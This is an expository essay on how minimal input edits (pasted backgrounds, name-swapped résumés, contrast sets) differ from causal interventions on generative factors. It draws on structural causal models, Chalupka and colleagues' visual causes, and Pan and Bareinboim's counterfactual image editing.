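# What a Minimal Input Edit Manipulates: Changing Pixels and Words versus Changing the Causes Behind Them

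## Minimal-edit tests and the causal ideas needed to read them

A minimal-edit test examines what a trained model relies on. The tester changes only a small part of one input and compares the model's output before and after. Researchers run these tests on image classifiers, language models and agents built from language models. Usually they want to know whether the output depends on what it should, or on something that merely tends to accompany it.

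A tester can cut a cow out of a photograph of a meadow and paste it onto a photograph of a beach. If a classifier answers "cow" for the first picture but not the second, the tester will suspect that it relied partly on the grass. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a similar pattern in unedited photographs. A commercial tagging service gave a cow on an alpine pasture the top label "cow", with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. In the paper's main experiment, which used pictures from motion-triggered wildlife cameras, a classifier trained at ten locations got 19% of images wrong at those locations and 41% wrong at new ones. But new locations differ in vegetation, camera and light, and any of these might explain the extra errors. Cutting and pasting appeals to testers because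 it leaves the cow's own pixels unchanged.

The other edit is to a résumé. The tester replaces the name at the top with one that readers associate with a different race, submits both versions, and compares the ratings. Education, experience and layout stay the same, and the tester hopes to learn whether the applicant's race affects the judgement. The design comes from labour economics. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts that résumés with White-sounding names drew more call-backs than otherwise identical ones with Black-sounding names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the design to fourteen language models, with 24,024 paired postings for each. The direction of the bias reversed across model generations, and only one model still favoured White-coded names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in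 Pain Management?* also describes a preregistered replication in which Vohra and Ravikiran varied only the name in hiring, lending and medical triage cases. None of their 36 planned comparisons survived statistical correction, and asking for a rating instead of a ranking mattered about as much as the demographic cues.

Testers also differ in how they describe what they changed. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compares résumé variants that differ only in the applicant's full name. It uses labels such as "Black female" as shorthand for what a name signals, not as facts about anyone's demographics.

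### Contrast sets and counterfactually augmented data

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, two words that differ in a single sound and therefore in meaning. In natural language processing, small edits became a standard tool around 2019 and 2020, through two practices whose names are still widely used.

One minimal-edit test is the contrast set. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* because they worried that test data share the quirks of training data. In one well-known collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear where one sentence follows from the other, so a model can score well by relying on those words instead of the logic. They proposed that the makers of a dataset slightly alter examples from their own test set by hand, in ways that usually change the correct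 answer. For example, one original sentence correctly states that two similar chow dogs are face to face in one of two photographs. Changing the dogs to cats or their number to three makes the sentence false.

Let x be the original example and d a measure of distance between inputs. The local decision boundary around x is the set of all pairs (x′, y′) in which x′ lies within a small distance ε of x and y′ is the correct label for x′. A contrast set is any sample of these pairs. Gardner and colleagues did not define d explicitly but relied on experts to judge which changes were small but meaningful. They scored models by contrast consistency, which counts a contrast set as correct only if the model is right on every example in it.

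The models of 2020 did badly on contrast sets. On a reading-comprehension dataset, the score fell from 79.9 on the original test to 54.2 on the contrast sets. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, while human accuracy hardly moved (94.3% and 93.9%). A grammatical parser was tested on which word a phrase belongs to, and it got every member of a contrast set right only 17.3% of the time. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", for example, the last phrase belongs to "talks", but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it belongs to "demanded". Those models are long obsolete, but one limit that Gardner and colleagues noted applies to any successor. Contrast sets can expose a model's failures, but passing them doesn't prove that the model handles every input near the original, because nobody can label all of those inputs.

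A contrast set changes the correct answer, so a model fails if its output stays the same. The cow and résumé edits leave the animal a cow and the applicant equally qualified, so the tester worries if the output changes. Other edits are chosen without regard to the correct answer. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, built a program that explains a model's prediction, right or wrong, by searching for a small, fluent edit that flips it. In a letter promising to meet Ann at the train station, the program changed the meeting place to her home and added "on foot", and the model's answer about how she would travel changed from "by train" to "on foot".

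The other practice, counterfactually augmented data, is meant for training as much as testing. People add edited copies of the original examples to a dataset, each with a new label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid editors to revise film reviews and other texts. The editors were told to make the new label apply, keep the text coherent, and change nothing unnecessarily. The researchers hoped that a model trained on both versions would stop relying on features that merely correlated with a label. They took the word "counterfactual" from the theory of causation, though their paper "does not call upon the mathematical machinery of causality". A small example is enough to show how that machinery works.

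### A structural causal model of a photograph

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each that determines its value from its causes and background noise. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, divide the variables into V, which the model explains, and U, which come from outside the model and which the modeller has chosen not to explain. One variable is a direct cause of another if it appears in the equation that determines the other's value. The formal definition by Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, also includes a probability distribution over U. "Noise" is the usual word for the U variables, but it is slightly misleading because they may stand for definite facts about a person or a scene that the model leaves out.

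Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, give a model of this kind for a collection of face photographs. It has three generative factors, meaning features of the world that help cause what an image contains: the person's age, gender and grey hair. (The paper's key has the values for young and old the wrong way round for its own probabilities.) With the key corrected and the symbols simplified, the equations are these:

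- Age: A = U₁, where 1 means old and 0 means young. U₁ is 1 with probability 0.6.
- Gender: F = U₂ if U₁ is 1, and F = 1 − U₂ if U₁ is 0, where F = 1 means female. U₂ is 1 with probability 0.4.
- Grey hair: H = U₃ if A is 1, and H = U₄ if A is 0, where H = 1 means grey. U₃ is 1 with probability 0.4 and U₄ with probability 0.2.
- Image: I = r(A, F, H, U₅), where r is the rendering process, here light and a camera, that turns the factors into pixels.

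The last noise term, U₅, covers whatever else shapes the picture. A smile depends only on U₅, while wrinkles also depend on the three factors.

In a group of 100 people that matches these probabilities exactly, 60 are old and 40 are young. Each age group has 24 women, so women make up 40% of the old, 60% of the young and 48% of everyone. Twenty-four of the old and eight of the young have grey hair, 32 people in all.

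A diagram of the model has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. One arrow runs from age to grey hair, and one runs from each of the three factors to the image. A variable's descendants are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forward, so grey hair is a descendant of age, and the image is a descendant of all three factors. Gender is not a descendant of age, because ageing does not change a person's gender. The two are correlated because the collection happens to contain older men and younger women. The equations express this by including U₁ in the equations for both age and gender, and the usual way to draw such a shared background is a double-headed arrow between the two.

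### Conditioning, intervention and counterfactual

Conditioning means learning that a variable has some value and updating one's beliefs about everything correlated with it. It is written P(Y | X = x), the probability of Y among the cases where X turns out to be x. Suppose we learn that a person in the collection is old. Of the 60 old people, 24 are women, so P(F = 1 | A = 1) is 0.40, down from 0.48 for the whole collection. Age is evidence about gender here, although neither causes the other. An effect is also evidence about its cause, even though the arrow runs from cause to effect. Of the 32 grey-haired people, 24 are old, so P(A = 1 | H = 1) is 0.75, up from 0.60.

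An intervention instead sets the variable by replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation unchanged. Pearl and colleagues write the result as P(Y | do(X = x)), the distribution that Y would have if everyone in the population had X fixed at x. Replacing A = U₁ with A = 1 makes all hundred people old. The equation for gender contains U₁ but not A, so P(F = 1 | do(A = 1)) stays at 0.48. The equation for grey hair does contain A, and the share of grey-haired people rises from 0.32 to 0.40.

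That 0.40 is also the share of grey hair among the people who were already old. Conditioning on age and intervening on it give the same result for hair because age and hair have no shared background in this model. They give different results for gender because age and gender do have one. Conditioning and intervention also differ when the variable being set is hair. Dyeing everybody's hair grey sets H to 1 but makes no one older, so P(A = 1 | do(H = 1)) is 0.60, whereas P(A = 1 | H = 1) is 0.75. *Diffusion Causal Models for Counterfactual Estimation* (2022) gives the general rule that only the descendants of the variable "will be modified by a given action".

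All this assumes that setting the variable has no side effects of its own. Pearl and colleagues state this assumption and give an example where it would fail, in which a drug may work differently on a patient who has to take it despite a religious objection. The modeller has to write any such side effects into the equations.

A counterfactual question is about how a particular case that has already turned out one way would have turned out if something had been different. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of a headache. Asking whether an aspirin will cure it is a question about an intervention. Once the aspirin has been taken and the headache has gone, asking whether the aspirin stopped it is a counterfactual question. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes interventions as looking forward in time and counterfactuals as looking back. Yₓ(u) denotes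 the value Y would have had in situation u if X had been x, where u lists the values of all the noise terms for that case.

For a young woman without grey hair in the same collection, we can ask how she would have looked if she had been old. Pearl and colleagues answer such questions in three steps.

1. Abduction: infer the background conditions from what one knows about the case. She is young, so U₁ is 0. A young person is female only if U₂ is 0, so that value is settled as well, and since her hair is not grey, U₄ is 0. U₃ decides whether she would be grey in old age. It has played no part in her life so far, and her age, gender and hair give no information about it, so it keeps its probability of 0.4.
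2. Action: set the factor. Strike out A = U₁ and write A = 1.
3. Prediction: compute the consequences with the noise values from the first step. U₁ and U₂ are both still 0, so F is 1 and she is a woman, with certainty. H is now equal to U₃, so she has grey hair with probability 0.4.

The rendering process then produces a picture from the new age, the old gender, the hair, and the same U₅, as far as the photograph reveals it. If she was smiling because of something in U₅, she is still smiling in the new picture.

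In the model, the probability that the person is a woman is 0.40 for someone who is observed to be old, 0.48 if everyone were made old, and 1 for this woman had she been old. These are answers to different questions, so none is a better estimate than the others. The three-step procedure covers all three. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) points out that leaving out the action step reduces the procedure to conditioning, and leaving out the abduction step reduces it to an intervention on the whole population.

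Sometimes the evidence determines every noise term exactly, so the answer is a single number rather than a probability. Pearl and colleagues describe a student, Joe, in a remedial programme, with all quantities measured in standard deviations from the average. Homework equals 0.5 times time in the programme plus noise, and the exam score equals 0.7 times time in the programme plus 0.4 times homework plus noise. Joe has 0.5 for time, 1 for homework and 1.5 for his score, so both noise terms must be 0.75. Had he doubled his homework to 2, his score would have been 0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75, or 1.9. This answer is specific to Joe because the noise terms were calculated from his own values.

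The same notation applies to text. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier f that predicts a diagnosis from a doctor's narrative X. The narrative depends on the diagnosis and on the house style of the hospital, Z. X(z) is the narrative that would have been written if the hospital had been z and the diagnosis had been the same, and f(X(z)) is the classifier's prediction from that narrative. Both X(z) and the picture of the young woman grown old are counterfactual inputs, meaning the text or image that would have resulted if one factor had been different and everything not caused by it had stayed the same.

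## The input edit and the factor intervention as two different experiments

An input edit changes pixels or tokens directly, as when a tester pastes a cow into a photo of a beach. A factor intervention sets one generative factor to a new value and lets the effects follow, including the image. If the factor is the cow's location, somebody has to move the cow to a beach and photograph it there. Both methods produce a picture of a cow on a beach. Testers often describe an input edit as if it were a factor intervention, but that description can be very wrong.

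### The gap between the two effects

1. The rendering process g makes the input from the generative factors Z and the noise U, so x = g(Z, U). For a photograph, Z includes the animal, the place and the weather.
2. The edit e works on x after the rendering has finished. It produces a new input, e(x), and leaves Z and U as they were. The cow in the edited picture still stood in a meadow.
3. The model f turns an input into a number, such as a score for the label "cow". Running f on both versions gives the edit's effect, f(e(x)) − f(x). The tester has both inputs and the model, so this is an exact measurement. (If the model samples its answers at random, the tester has to average over many runs.)
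4. Setting the factor to its new value, letting its descendants respond and rendering again with the same U gives the counterfactual input x*. The factor's effect is f(x*) − f(x).
5. Anyone who reads the edit's effect as the factor's effect is therefore wrong by the difference between them, in which f(x) cancels:

[f(e(x)) − f(x)] − [f(x*) − f(x)] = f(e(x)) − f(x*)

We can't compute this gap for an ordinary photograph because we don't have x*. The cow was in the meadow when the photograph was taken, and no later photograph will have the same U.

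Suppose the classifier gives the meadow picture a score of 0.95, the pasted picture 0.55, and the picture we would have got on a real beach 0.80 (these scores are invented). The edit's effect is −0.40 and the factor's effect is −0.15. A tester who treats the first as the second overstates the model's dependence on place by 0.25, perhaps because the cut-out edge around the cow lowered the score. The same error can also hide a dependence. A real beach would change the colour of the light falling on the cow, but pasting leaves the meadow's light in the cow's pixels. If the classifier relies on that colour, the score may stay at 0.95, and the tester will conclude that place makes no difference.

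The gap is zero if the edit yields x* exactly, or if e(x) and x* differ only in ways that don't change the output of f. For an audit that reports only an average, it is enough that the gaps average to zero across inputs. Gaps of opposite sign can cancel, but pasting does not ensure that they do.

In *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment in which the edit did yield x*. They generated images of a single red or green bar and trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one version of the data, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. They then flipped the bar's colour in each test image, keeping its position and width. Colour affects only the bar's pixels in these images, so each recoloured image is exactly what the generating program would have drawn with the other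 colour. The average change in the output was zero. With enough training data, the network had learned to ignore colour despite the correlation. TCAV, an explanation method based on correlations, gave colour a score of 1.0 for the same network.

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect of a feature C as the average of f with C set to 1, minus the average with C set to 0. They mark both averages with g, the process that generates the images, because the effect depends on it. For a car in a street scene, they allow g to be either the natural process behind street photographs or a controlled process that pastes one fixed picture of a car onto existing images. On this view, an edit's effect is a valid factor effect for images made by pasting, but it is a mistake to apply the same number to photographs.

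A pasted picture can look convincing without being close enough to x*. Image classifiers can fail badly after changes that seem minor to people, so two pictures that a person can hardly tell apart may get very different outputs. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives such failures as one reason for wanting explanations. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (2026) makes a similar point about generated images. Its method has the lowest pixel error in seven of eight comparisons, yet it warns that "sharper images alone are insufficient" for a causal reading. It asks for independent checks that the target changed, that the target's descendants responded, and that everything else stayed the same.

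### The objection that only pixels matter

Many researchers who explain classifiers would say that the meadow behind the pixels is irrelevant. A classifier is a function of pixels, so it gives identical arrays the same output whatever their history. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) write in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that classifiers work "over data, not over what the image represents". They treat a classifier as a two-layer causal model in which the pixels are the causes and the classification is the effect. Their program, ReX, covers parts of an image and looks for a small set of pixels that is enough by itself to keep the original label. On average these sets make up 3% to 5% of the image.

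The two-layer model assumes that pixels are causally independent, so covering some does not alter the others. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses the same assumption on a brain scan in which a classifier has missed a tumour. It searches for approximately the smallest change that would make the classifier output "tumor".

Janzing and colleagues defend this approach by distinguishing an object's true features from the values fed into the algorithm. Normally the two agree, but an experimenter can set the inputs to anything. The inputs cause the output, and the experimenter can work out their effects without knowing how the true features cause one another. The researchers' argument concerned Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features by averaging what each feature adds over every order in which the features could become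 known. For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ ignores its second input, but it might be applied to data in which the two features are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. For the input (1, 1), learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is also 1, so a calculation based on conditioning gives x₂ a credit of 1/4. A calculation that sets x₂ and leaves x₁ to vary as usual gives x₂ no credit. Janzing and colleagues prefer the second answer because the model ignores x₂.

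The objection is correct about f, and it is compatible with the formula for the gap, because f(x*) is also the output of f on an array of pixels. We need facts about cows, beaches and sunlight only to determine which array x* is. If e(x) and x* are the same array, its history makes no difference to the output, but they are usually different arrays.

Pixels are independent of one another when someone edits an image, but not in general when a camera photographs a scene. Chockler and colleagues make a stronger claim than they need to when they write that placing a real object in front of the subject leaves the uncovered pixels unchanged. A real object can change those pixels by casting a shadow, reflecting light onto its surroundings or altering the camera's exposure, whereas a patch of colour laid over a finished file cannot. Chockler and Halpern (2024) are more cautious in the earlier paper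 *Explaining Image Classifiers*. They take independence as an assumption from previous work, and they describe a pair of pixels in which switching the first on turns the second off. They add that real images may well contain causal connections between pixels, that no existing method of explanation deals with them, and that good explanations will have to.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) replied to Janzing and colleagues in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right calculation depends on what one wants to know. In their first example, a model predicted whether applicants would default on a loan. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by importance and replaced up to ten of them, one after another, with the average value. The predicted risk fell much faster when they ranked the features by setting inputs than when they ranked them by conditioning. In the second example,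 they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Here the ranking by conditioning recovered more of the 40 true genes, because it spread credit over the whole group. They concluded that it was best to be true to the model for the loans and true to the data for the genes. *Null importance* (2026) likewise defines causal relevance separately from whether a feature is associated with the outcome or helps to predict it. A feature has no causal relevance if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the outcome unchanged.

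In the loan example, overwriting one number in the application is an input edit. An applicant has to change a fact about their finances, and closing several bank accounts, for instance, could change other entries on the form besides the number of accounts. Neither of the two calculations that Chen and colleagues compare gives the result of such an action, because setting an input leaves out the action's effects on other entries, and conditioning includes correlations that the action would not create.

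The objection is best met by asking what the tester wants to find out.

- Can someone fool the model by tampering with a picture? A person who tampers submits e(x), so f(e(x)) answers the question and x* has no part in it. The tester only has to use the kind of tampering that is likely to occur.
- Which feature of the image does the model use? Edits can answer this as well, if the tester makes many of them and varies one image feature at a time. The answer might be "green texture in the lower half of the frame", and it holds however the texture got there.
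- Would the model have given a different answer about this cow if she had been on a beach? This requires x*, or an edit for which the tester has good reason to expect the same output as for x*.
- How well will the model do in new places? This calls for photographs taken there, like those from the new camera locations that Beery and colleagues used. Whatever else changes with the location belongs in a forecast of accuracy, since it will be there when the model is used, but it spoils a claim about the place alone.

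The objection holds for the first two questions but not for the last two. The usual descriptions of minimal-edit tests ("the effect of the background", "the effect of the applicant's race") sound like answers to the last two.

### Visual causes

*Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) defines exactly what it means for a feature of an image to cause a response. The definition applies to any "target behaviour" T that either occurs or does not, which can be the response of a person, an animal, a neuron or a robot to an image I. Hidden variables in the world produce the image, and some of them may also influence the behaviour without acting through the image.

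Their running example has two hidden variables, each on or off with equal probability. When H₁ is on, the image contains a vertical bar, and when H₂ is on, it contains a horizontal bar. The behaviour depends on whether the image has a horizontal bar and, separately, on H₁. The vertical bar has no effect on the behaviour, but it helps to predict it because it appears exactly when H₁ is on. Eberhardt's *Causal Macro Variables* gives probabilities for the example, which are restated below as simple fractions for the chance that the behaviour occurs.

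| Bars in the image | Chance of T when the image arises naturally | Chance of T when an experimenter makes the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1/6 |
| Vertical only | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Horizontal only | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Both | 1 | 5/6 |

The last column follows from the middle one. Showing a blank image does not affect H₁, which is still on half the time. Without a horizontal bar, the chance of T is 0 when H₁ is off and 1/3 when H₁ is on, so the average is 1/6. Drawing in a vertical bar gives the same average for the same reason.

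Chalupka and colleagues write man(I = i) for an input edit by the experimenter, which changes the image to i but "does not change the underlying 'world'". The probability P(T | man(I = i)) is the sum of P(T | i, h) P(h) over hidden states h. Ordinary prediction replaces P(h) with P(h | i), the probability of the hidden state given the image.

Each column of the table sorts the images into groups. The observational partition groups two images together if seeing either one gives the same prediction of T, which produces four groups here. The causal partition groups them together if making either one has the same effect on T, which produces two groups, images with a horizontal bar and images without. Chalupka and colleagues define the visual cause of T as the variable C that records an image's causal group. The spurious correlate S distinguishes the observational groups within each causal group,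 and in this example it records the vertical bar. Together, C and S predict T as well as the whole image does, and no variable with lower entropy (roughly, a simpler variable) can do the same.

The pixels make up C rather than cause it, as atoms make up a table, so nobody can change C without changing pixels. A feature may also cause one behaviour while only predicting another. A barometer's needle predicts the weather without influencing it, but seeing the needle can make someone pack an umbrella.

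The example also shows how different the effects of an edit and a factor intervention can be. Drawing a vertical bar does not change the chance of T. Switching H₁ on in the world adds the same bar but raises the chance of T from 1/3 to 2/3, because H₁ also acts on the behaviour directly. H₁ cannot act directly on an image classifier, which receives only the image. If T is a classifier's output, prediction and manipulation therefore agree for every image, and the two partitions are the same. For a classifier, the edit and the factor intervention differ in effect only because e(x) differs from x*.

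Chalupka and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the labels in standard image collections, which they count as experimental results because people assigned them after looking at the pictures. Minimal-edit tests can then be described as comparing two causal partitions, one belonging to the people who supply the labels and the other to the classifier. Pasting a cow onto a beach leaves the picture in the same group for the people ("cow") but may move it to a different group for the classifier. The edits in a contrast set move the example to a different group for the people.

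### From prediction to cause with few experiments

Finding the causal partition by brute force would take an experiment on every possible image. The main theorem of Chalupka and colleagues, the Causal Coarsening Theorem, reduces the work. For any observational partition, almost all the probability distributions of the assumed form that give rise to it have a causal partition that is a coarsening of it. The causal groups in these cases come from merging observational groups, never from splitting them. "Almost all" means all except a set of measure zero, which has no volume in the space of possible distributions.

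A simpler version, in which the observational partition is not fixed beforehand, shows how the proof works. If we fix how T depends on the image and the hidden variables, and how common each hidden state is, we also fix the causal group of every image. Only how often each hidden state produces each image can still vary. For the theorem to fail, two images with different effects would have to give the same prediction of T, which requires those frequencies to satisfy a polynomial equation. Some frequencies violate the equation, so by a standard result its solutions have measure zero. There are only finitely many pairs of images, so all the failures together have measure zero. The full proof applies the same argument only to distributions that share a given observational partition. Eberhardt's later statement of the theorem lists its conditions as discrete distributions, no causal feedback and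 a technical assumption about the confounding.

Failures can still happen even if they have measure zero. Chalupka and colleagues give counterexamples, and the bar example becomes one if 1/3 and 2/3 both become 1/2. T is then equally likely whether we observe an image with only a vertical bar or one with only a horizontal bar, but making the first image gives T a chance of 1/4 and making the second gives it 3/4. Slightly different numbers would break the tie, but someone who designs a symmetrical system could easily produce it. With limited data, near-ties cause the same problem.

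When the theorem holds, a researcher can learn the observational groups from ordinary data, pick one image from each, and run one experiment per group. In the bar example, four experiments are enough. The theorem limits which distinctions could matter, but experiments are still needed to show which ones do. *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (2020) therefore overstates the result when it describes it as a proof that the causal grouping can almost always be learned from observational data instead of experiments. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) presents a generalisation that includes these groupings as a special case. It also notes that this work, unlike attempts to recover the hidden causes that generated the data, compresses the image and assumes nothing about what produced it.

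### The manipulator function

Chalupka and colleagues also wanted a program that could change the visual cause. Their manipulator function takes an image i and a desired causal group k, and returns the image in group k that is closest to i. The measure of distance is a choice, and their experiments used Euclidean distance between pixel values.

To learn the function, they first train a neural network to estimate each image's causal group. The program then looks for new images that balance getting the desired answer from the network with staying close to the original. The researchers show these images to the person or system under study, record the actual response, add the results to the training data, retrain the network and repeat. Testing the edits on the person or system under study distinguishes this method from a search for edits that merely flip the network's answer.

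They tried it first on images generated from the bar example, where the true cause is known. After the first round, almost 40% of the manipulations failed to produce the intended change. After twenty rounds, about 6% failed, and the program changed fewer irrelevant pixels. It had learned to add and remove horizontal bars and to ignore vertical ones.

The other experiment used handwritten digits, and the behaviour was a person's judgement of whether an image contained a particular digit, such as a 7. The researchers trained ten networks, one for each digit, and each network altered 1,000 images. Five online annotators judged each altered image by majority vote, and each round used 200 annotators. Errors again fell from round to round, but the edits grew larger, whereas in the bar experiment their size had stayed roughly constant. Turning a 9 into something that people read as a 0 required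 changing whole strokes, and the network had classified images with the early, smaller edits as the intended digit more often than the annotators had. Chalupka and colleagues note that the procedure resembles training a classifier to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make it misclassify them.

The manipulator does not check that the spurious correlate stays the same. It makes the smallest change it can find and relies on the change being small enough to leave other things alone. People who make minimal edits by hand hope for the same. This can fail with the bars. A horizontal bar is a complete row of black pixels, so turning any one of them white removes it. If a vertical bar crosses the row, whitening the pixel at the crossing is as small a change as whitening any other, but it removes both bars. In either case, a person would probably say that the bars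 were still there.

### Ambiguous manipulations

For their macro-variables, Chalupka and colleagues define an intervention as a change to the image that gives C its new value and keeps S the same. They need the second condition because a coarse description such as "contains a bar" covers many images that may have different effects. Spirtes and Scheines had illustrated the general problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* by imagining researchers who recommend lowering total cholesterol to prevent heart disease. The researchers don't know that there are two kinds of cholesterol, LDL, which causes the disease, and HDL, which prevents it.

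| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

"Set total cholesterol to medium" could mean either of two interventions. One sets HDL high and LDL low, which gives a 0.1 chance of heart disease, and the other sets HDL low and LDL high, which gives a 0.8 chance. In the example, HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL, independently, in 40%, so the chance of heart disease in the whole population is about 0.48. Setting cholesterol to medium can therefore be much better or much worse than doing nothing. Among people who already have medium cholesterol, the chance is about 0.61, but that figure is an average weighted by how common each combination is, so it does not predict the result of either intervention.

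A researcher asked for the effect could report both values, assign probabilities to the different ways of reaching medium, or reply "can't tell". Reporting only one value would be misleading, and Spirtes and Scheines point out that a randomised trial does this. A trial of a drug that raises HDL gives a different answer from a trial of a drug that raises LDL, and neither trial shows that the answer depends on the drug. Randomisation protects against confounding, but it doesn't fix a treatment that has not been fully specified.

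The ambiguity goes away if the different routes have the same effect. In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching medium total cholesterol give a 0.3 chance of heart disease, so the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease is determinate. Its effect on another disease can still be ambiguous. That disease occurs in 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL, so its probability depends heavily on how one reaches medium. Eberhardt's resulting rule for building variables is to merge states that have the same causal effect and to stop where merging would make a manipulation ambiguous.

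The same difficulty arises with images in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2015). A simulated group of neurons fires in a joint pulse with probability 0.8 if the picture has a horizontal bar, and never otherwise. If an experimenter is told only to show a picture with a vertical bar, the chance of a pulse is 0 or 0.8, depending on whether the picture also contains a horizontal bar. The vertical bar has no influence on the pulse, so adding one to a given picture and holding the rest fixed does not change the chance of a pulse.

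"Change the background" is an instruction of this kind. A beach can be dry sand at noon or wet sand at dusk, with or without surf behind the cow's legs. The tester can blur the seam or leave it sharp, and can paint a shadow under the hooves or leave it out. Suppose that a classifier gives the cow a score of 0.9 on dry sand and 0.4 in front of surf. The average is 0.65 if the tester collected equal numbers of each picture, but it changes with the mix, just as the figure of 0.61 depended on the mix of HDL and LDL in the population. "Remove the background" is no better defined, since the tester can replace it with grey, black, blur or random noise, and a model may respond differently to each. ReX has the same problem, because it has to replace the pixels it covers with something.

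Trying several versions and reporting the spread takes little work, and a wide spread shows that "the effect of the background" has no single value for that model. A narrow spread is harder to interpret, because it shows only that the model's output hardly depends on how the versions differ. All the pasted versions still have the meadow's light on the cow and the same outline around her. If the model responds to either of those, every version will be off by a similar amount, and the narrow spread will hide the gap between f(e(x)) and f(x*).

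The factor intervention can be ambiguous too. "If the cow had been on a beach" leaves open whether the cow would have been there at the same hour and in the same weather. A structural causal model removes that ambiguity because its equations specify which other features change when the place changes and which stay the same.

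## What should change along with a factor, and what should stay fixed

*Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) proves which features of a picture an edit should change and which it should leave alone, given a structural causal model of the scene. In the main example, an old woman stands in a sunny garden without an umbrella, and the edit makes the day rainy.

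### The factorisation theorem

Let i be the original image and i′ a candidate for the edited one. The edit gives the factor X a new value x′. The non-descendants of X have values nd in the original and nd′ in the candidate, its descendants have values de′ in the candidate, and v lists the values of all the factors in the original. A bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The probability that the image would have been i′ is then:

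P(Iₓ′ = i′ | I = i) = 1[X = x′ in i′] × 1[nd′ = nd] × P(DEₓ′ = de′ | v)

- The first term requires the edit to work. If the sun is still shining in i′, the probability is zero.
- The second term requires every non-descendant to keep its value. Weather does not cause a woman's age or pose, so a picture in which either has changed also has probability zero.
- The third term is the probability, under the true causal model, that the descendants would have had the values they have in i′. Weather influences whether people carry umbrellas, so this term determines how often an umbrella should appear.

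The proof assumes that someone who knew the rendering process could recover every factor from the image. Questions about images can then be restated as questions about factors. Intervening on X sets its value and leaves its non-descendants unchanged, so only its descendants remain uncertain. The assumption fails for anything the image doesn't show, such as an umbrella folded up in a handbag.

Pan and Bareinboim give equations for the example. It rains if U₁ is 1, which has probability 0.2. A woman is young if exactly one of U₁ and U₂ is 1, and U₂ is 1 with probability 0.4. Young women therefore make up 40% of the women in sunny pictures and 60% of those in rainy ones, although neither weather nor age causes the other. A woman has an umbrella if she is the kind of person who carries one and the weather prompts her to take it. 80% of old women and 20% of young women meet the first condition.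 For the second, rain prompts 90% of women and sunshine prompts the other 10%.

Among 100 old women in sunny gardens, eight have umbrellas and 92 do not. If it had rained, 72 of the 100 would have had one, all of them among the 92 who have none in the sun. The woman in the photograph has no umbrella, so the probability that she would have had one in the rain is 72/92, or 0.78. For an old woman in a rainy picture, the probability is 0.72. It is higher for the woman in the photograph because we know she isn't one of the eight who carry umbrellas only in the sun.

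The theorem usually allows more than one correct picture. An editor that worked perfectly would add an umbrella in about 78 of 100 attempts and would never change the woman's age. A single result without an umbrella is therefore no sign of a fault, but a single result with a young woman is. (Whether anyone could learn the 0.78 from photographs and labels, without being given the equations, is a separate question.)

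### Two editing methods that fail in opposite ways

Pan and Bareinboim compared their editor with two earlier methods. All three use a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. DDPM inversion recovers noise from which the model could have produced the original picture, then generates a new picture from that noise with "rainy" in the description. Delta denoising score (DDS) compares the old and new descriptions and is meant to change only what differs between them.

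DDPM inversion and DDS both added rain to the photograph. DDPM inversion also changed the woman and the garden, which violates the second term of the theorem. DDS preserved them but added no umbrella and kept the shadows of a sunny day, so it failed on the third term. Pan and Bareinboim's editor kept the woman, gave her an umbrella and softened the shadows. For photographs like this one, they show only example pictures and report no counts. The two rival methods date from 2023 and 2024, so newer editors may do better.

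They also ran a controlled test on images of coloured handwritten digits, each with a coloured bar. The digit influences the bar's width but not the colours. Changing a red 1 with a thin red bar into a 7 should therefore leave both colours alone and, by their equations, thicken the bar with probability 0.75. A generator that relied on correlations sometimes turned the digit or the bar green. Another, designed to preserve the rest of the picture, left the bar thin. Their own method kept the colours and thickened the bar about as often as it should.

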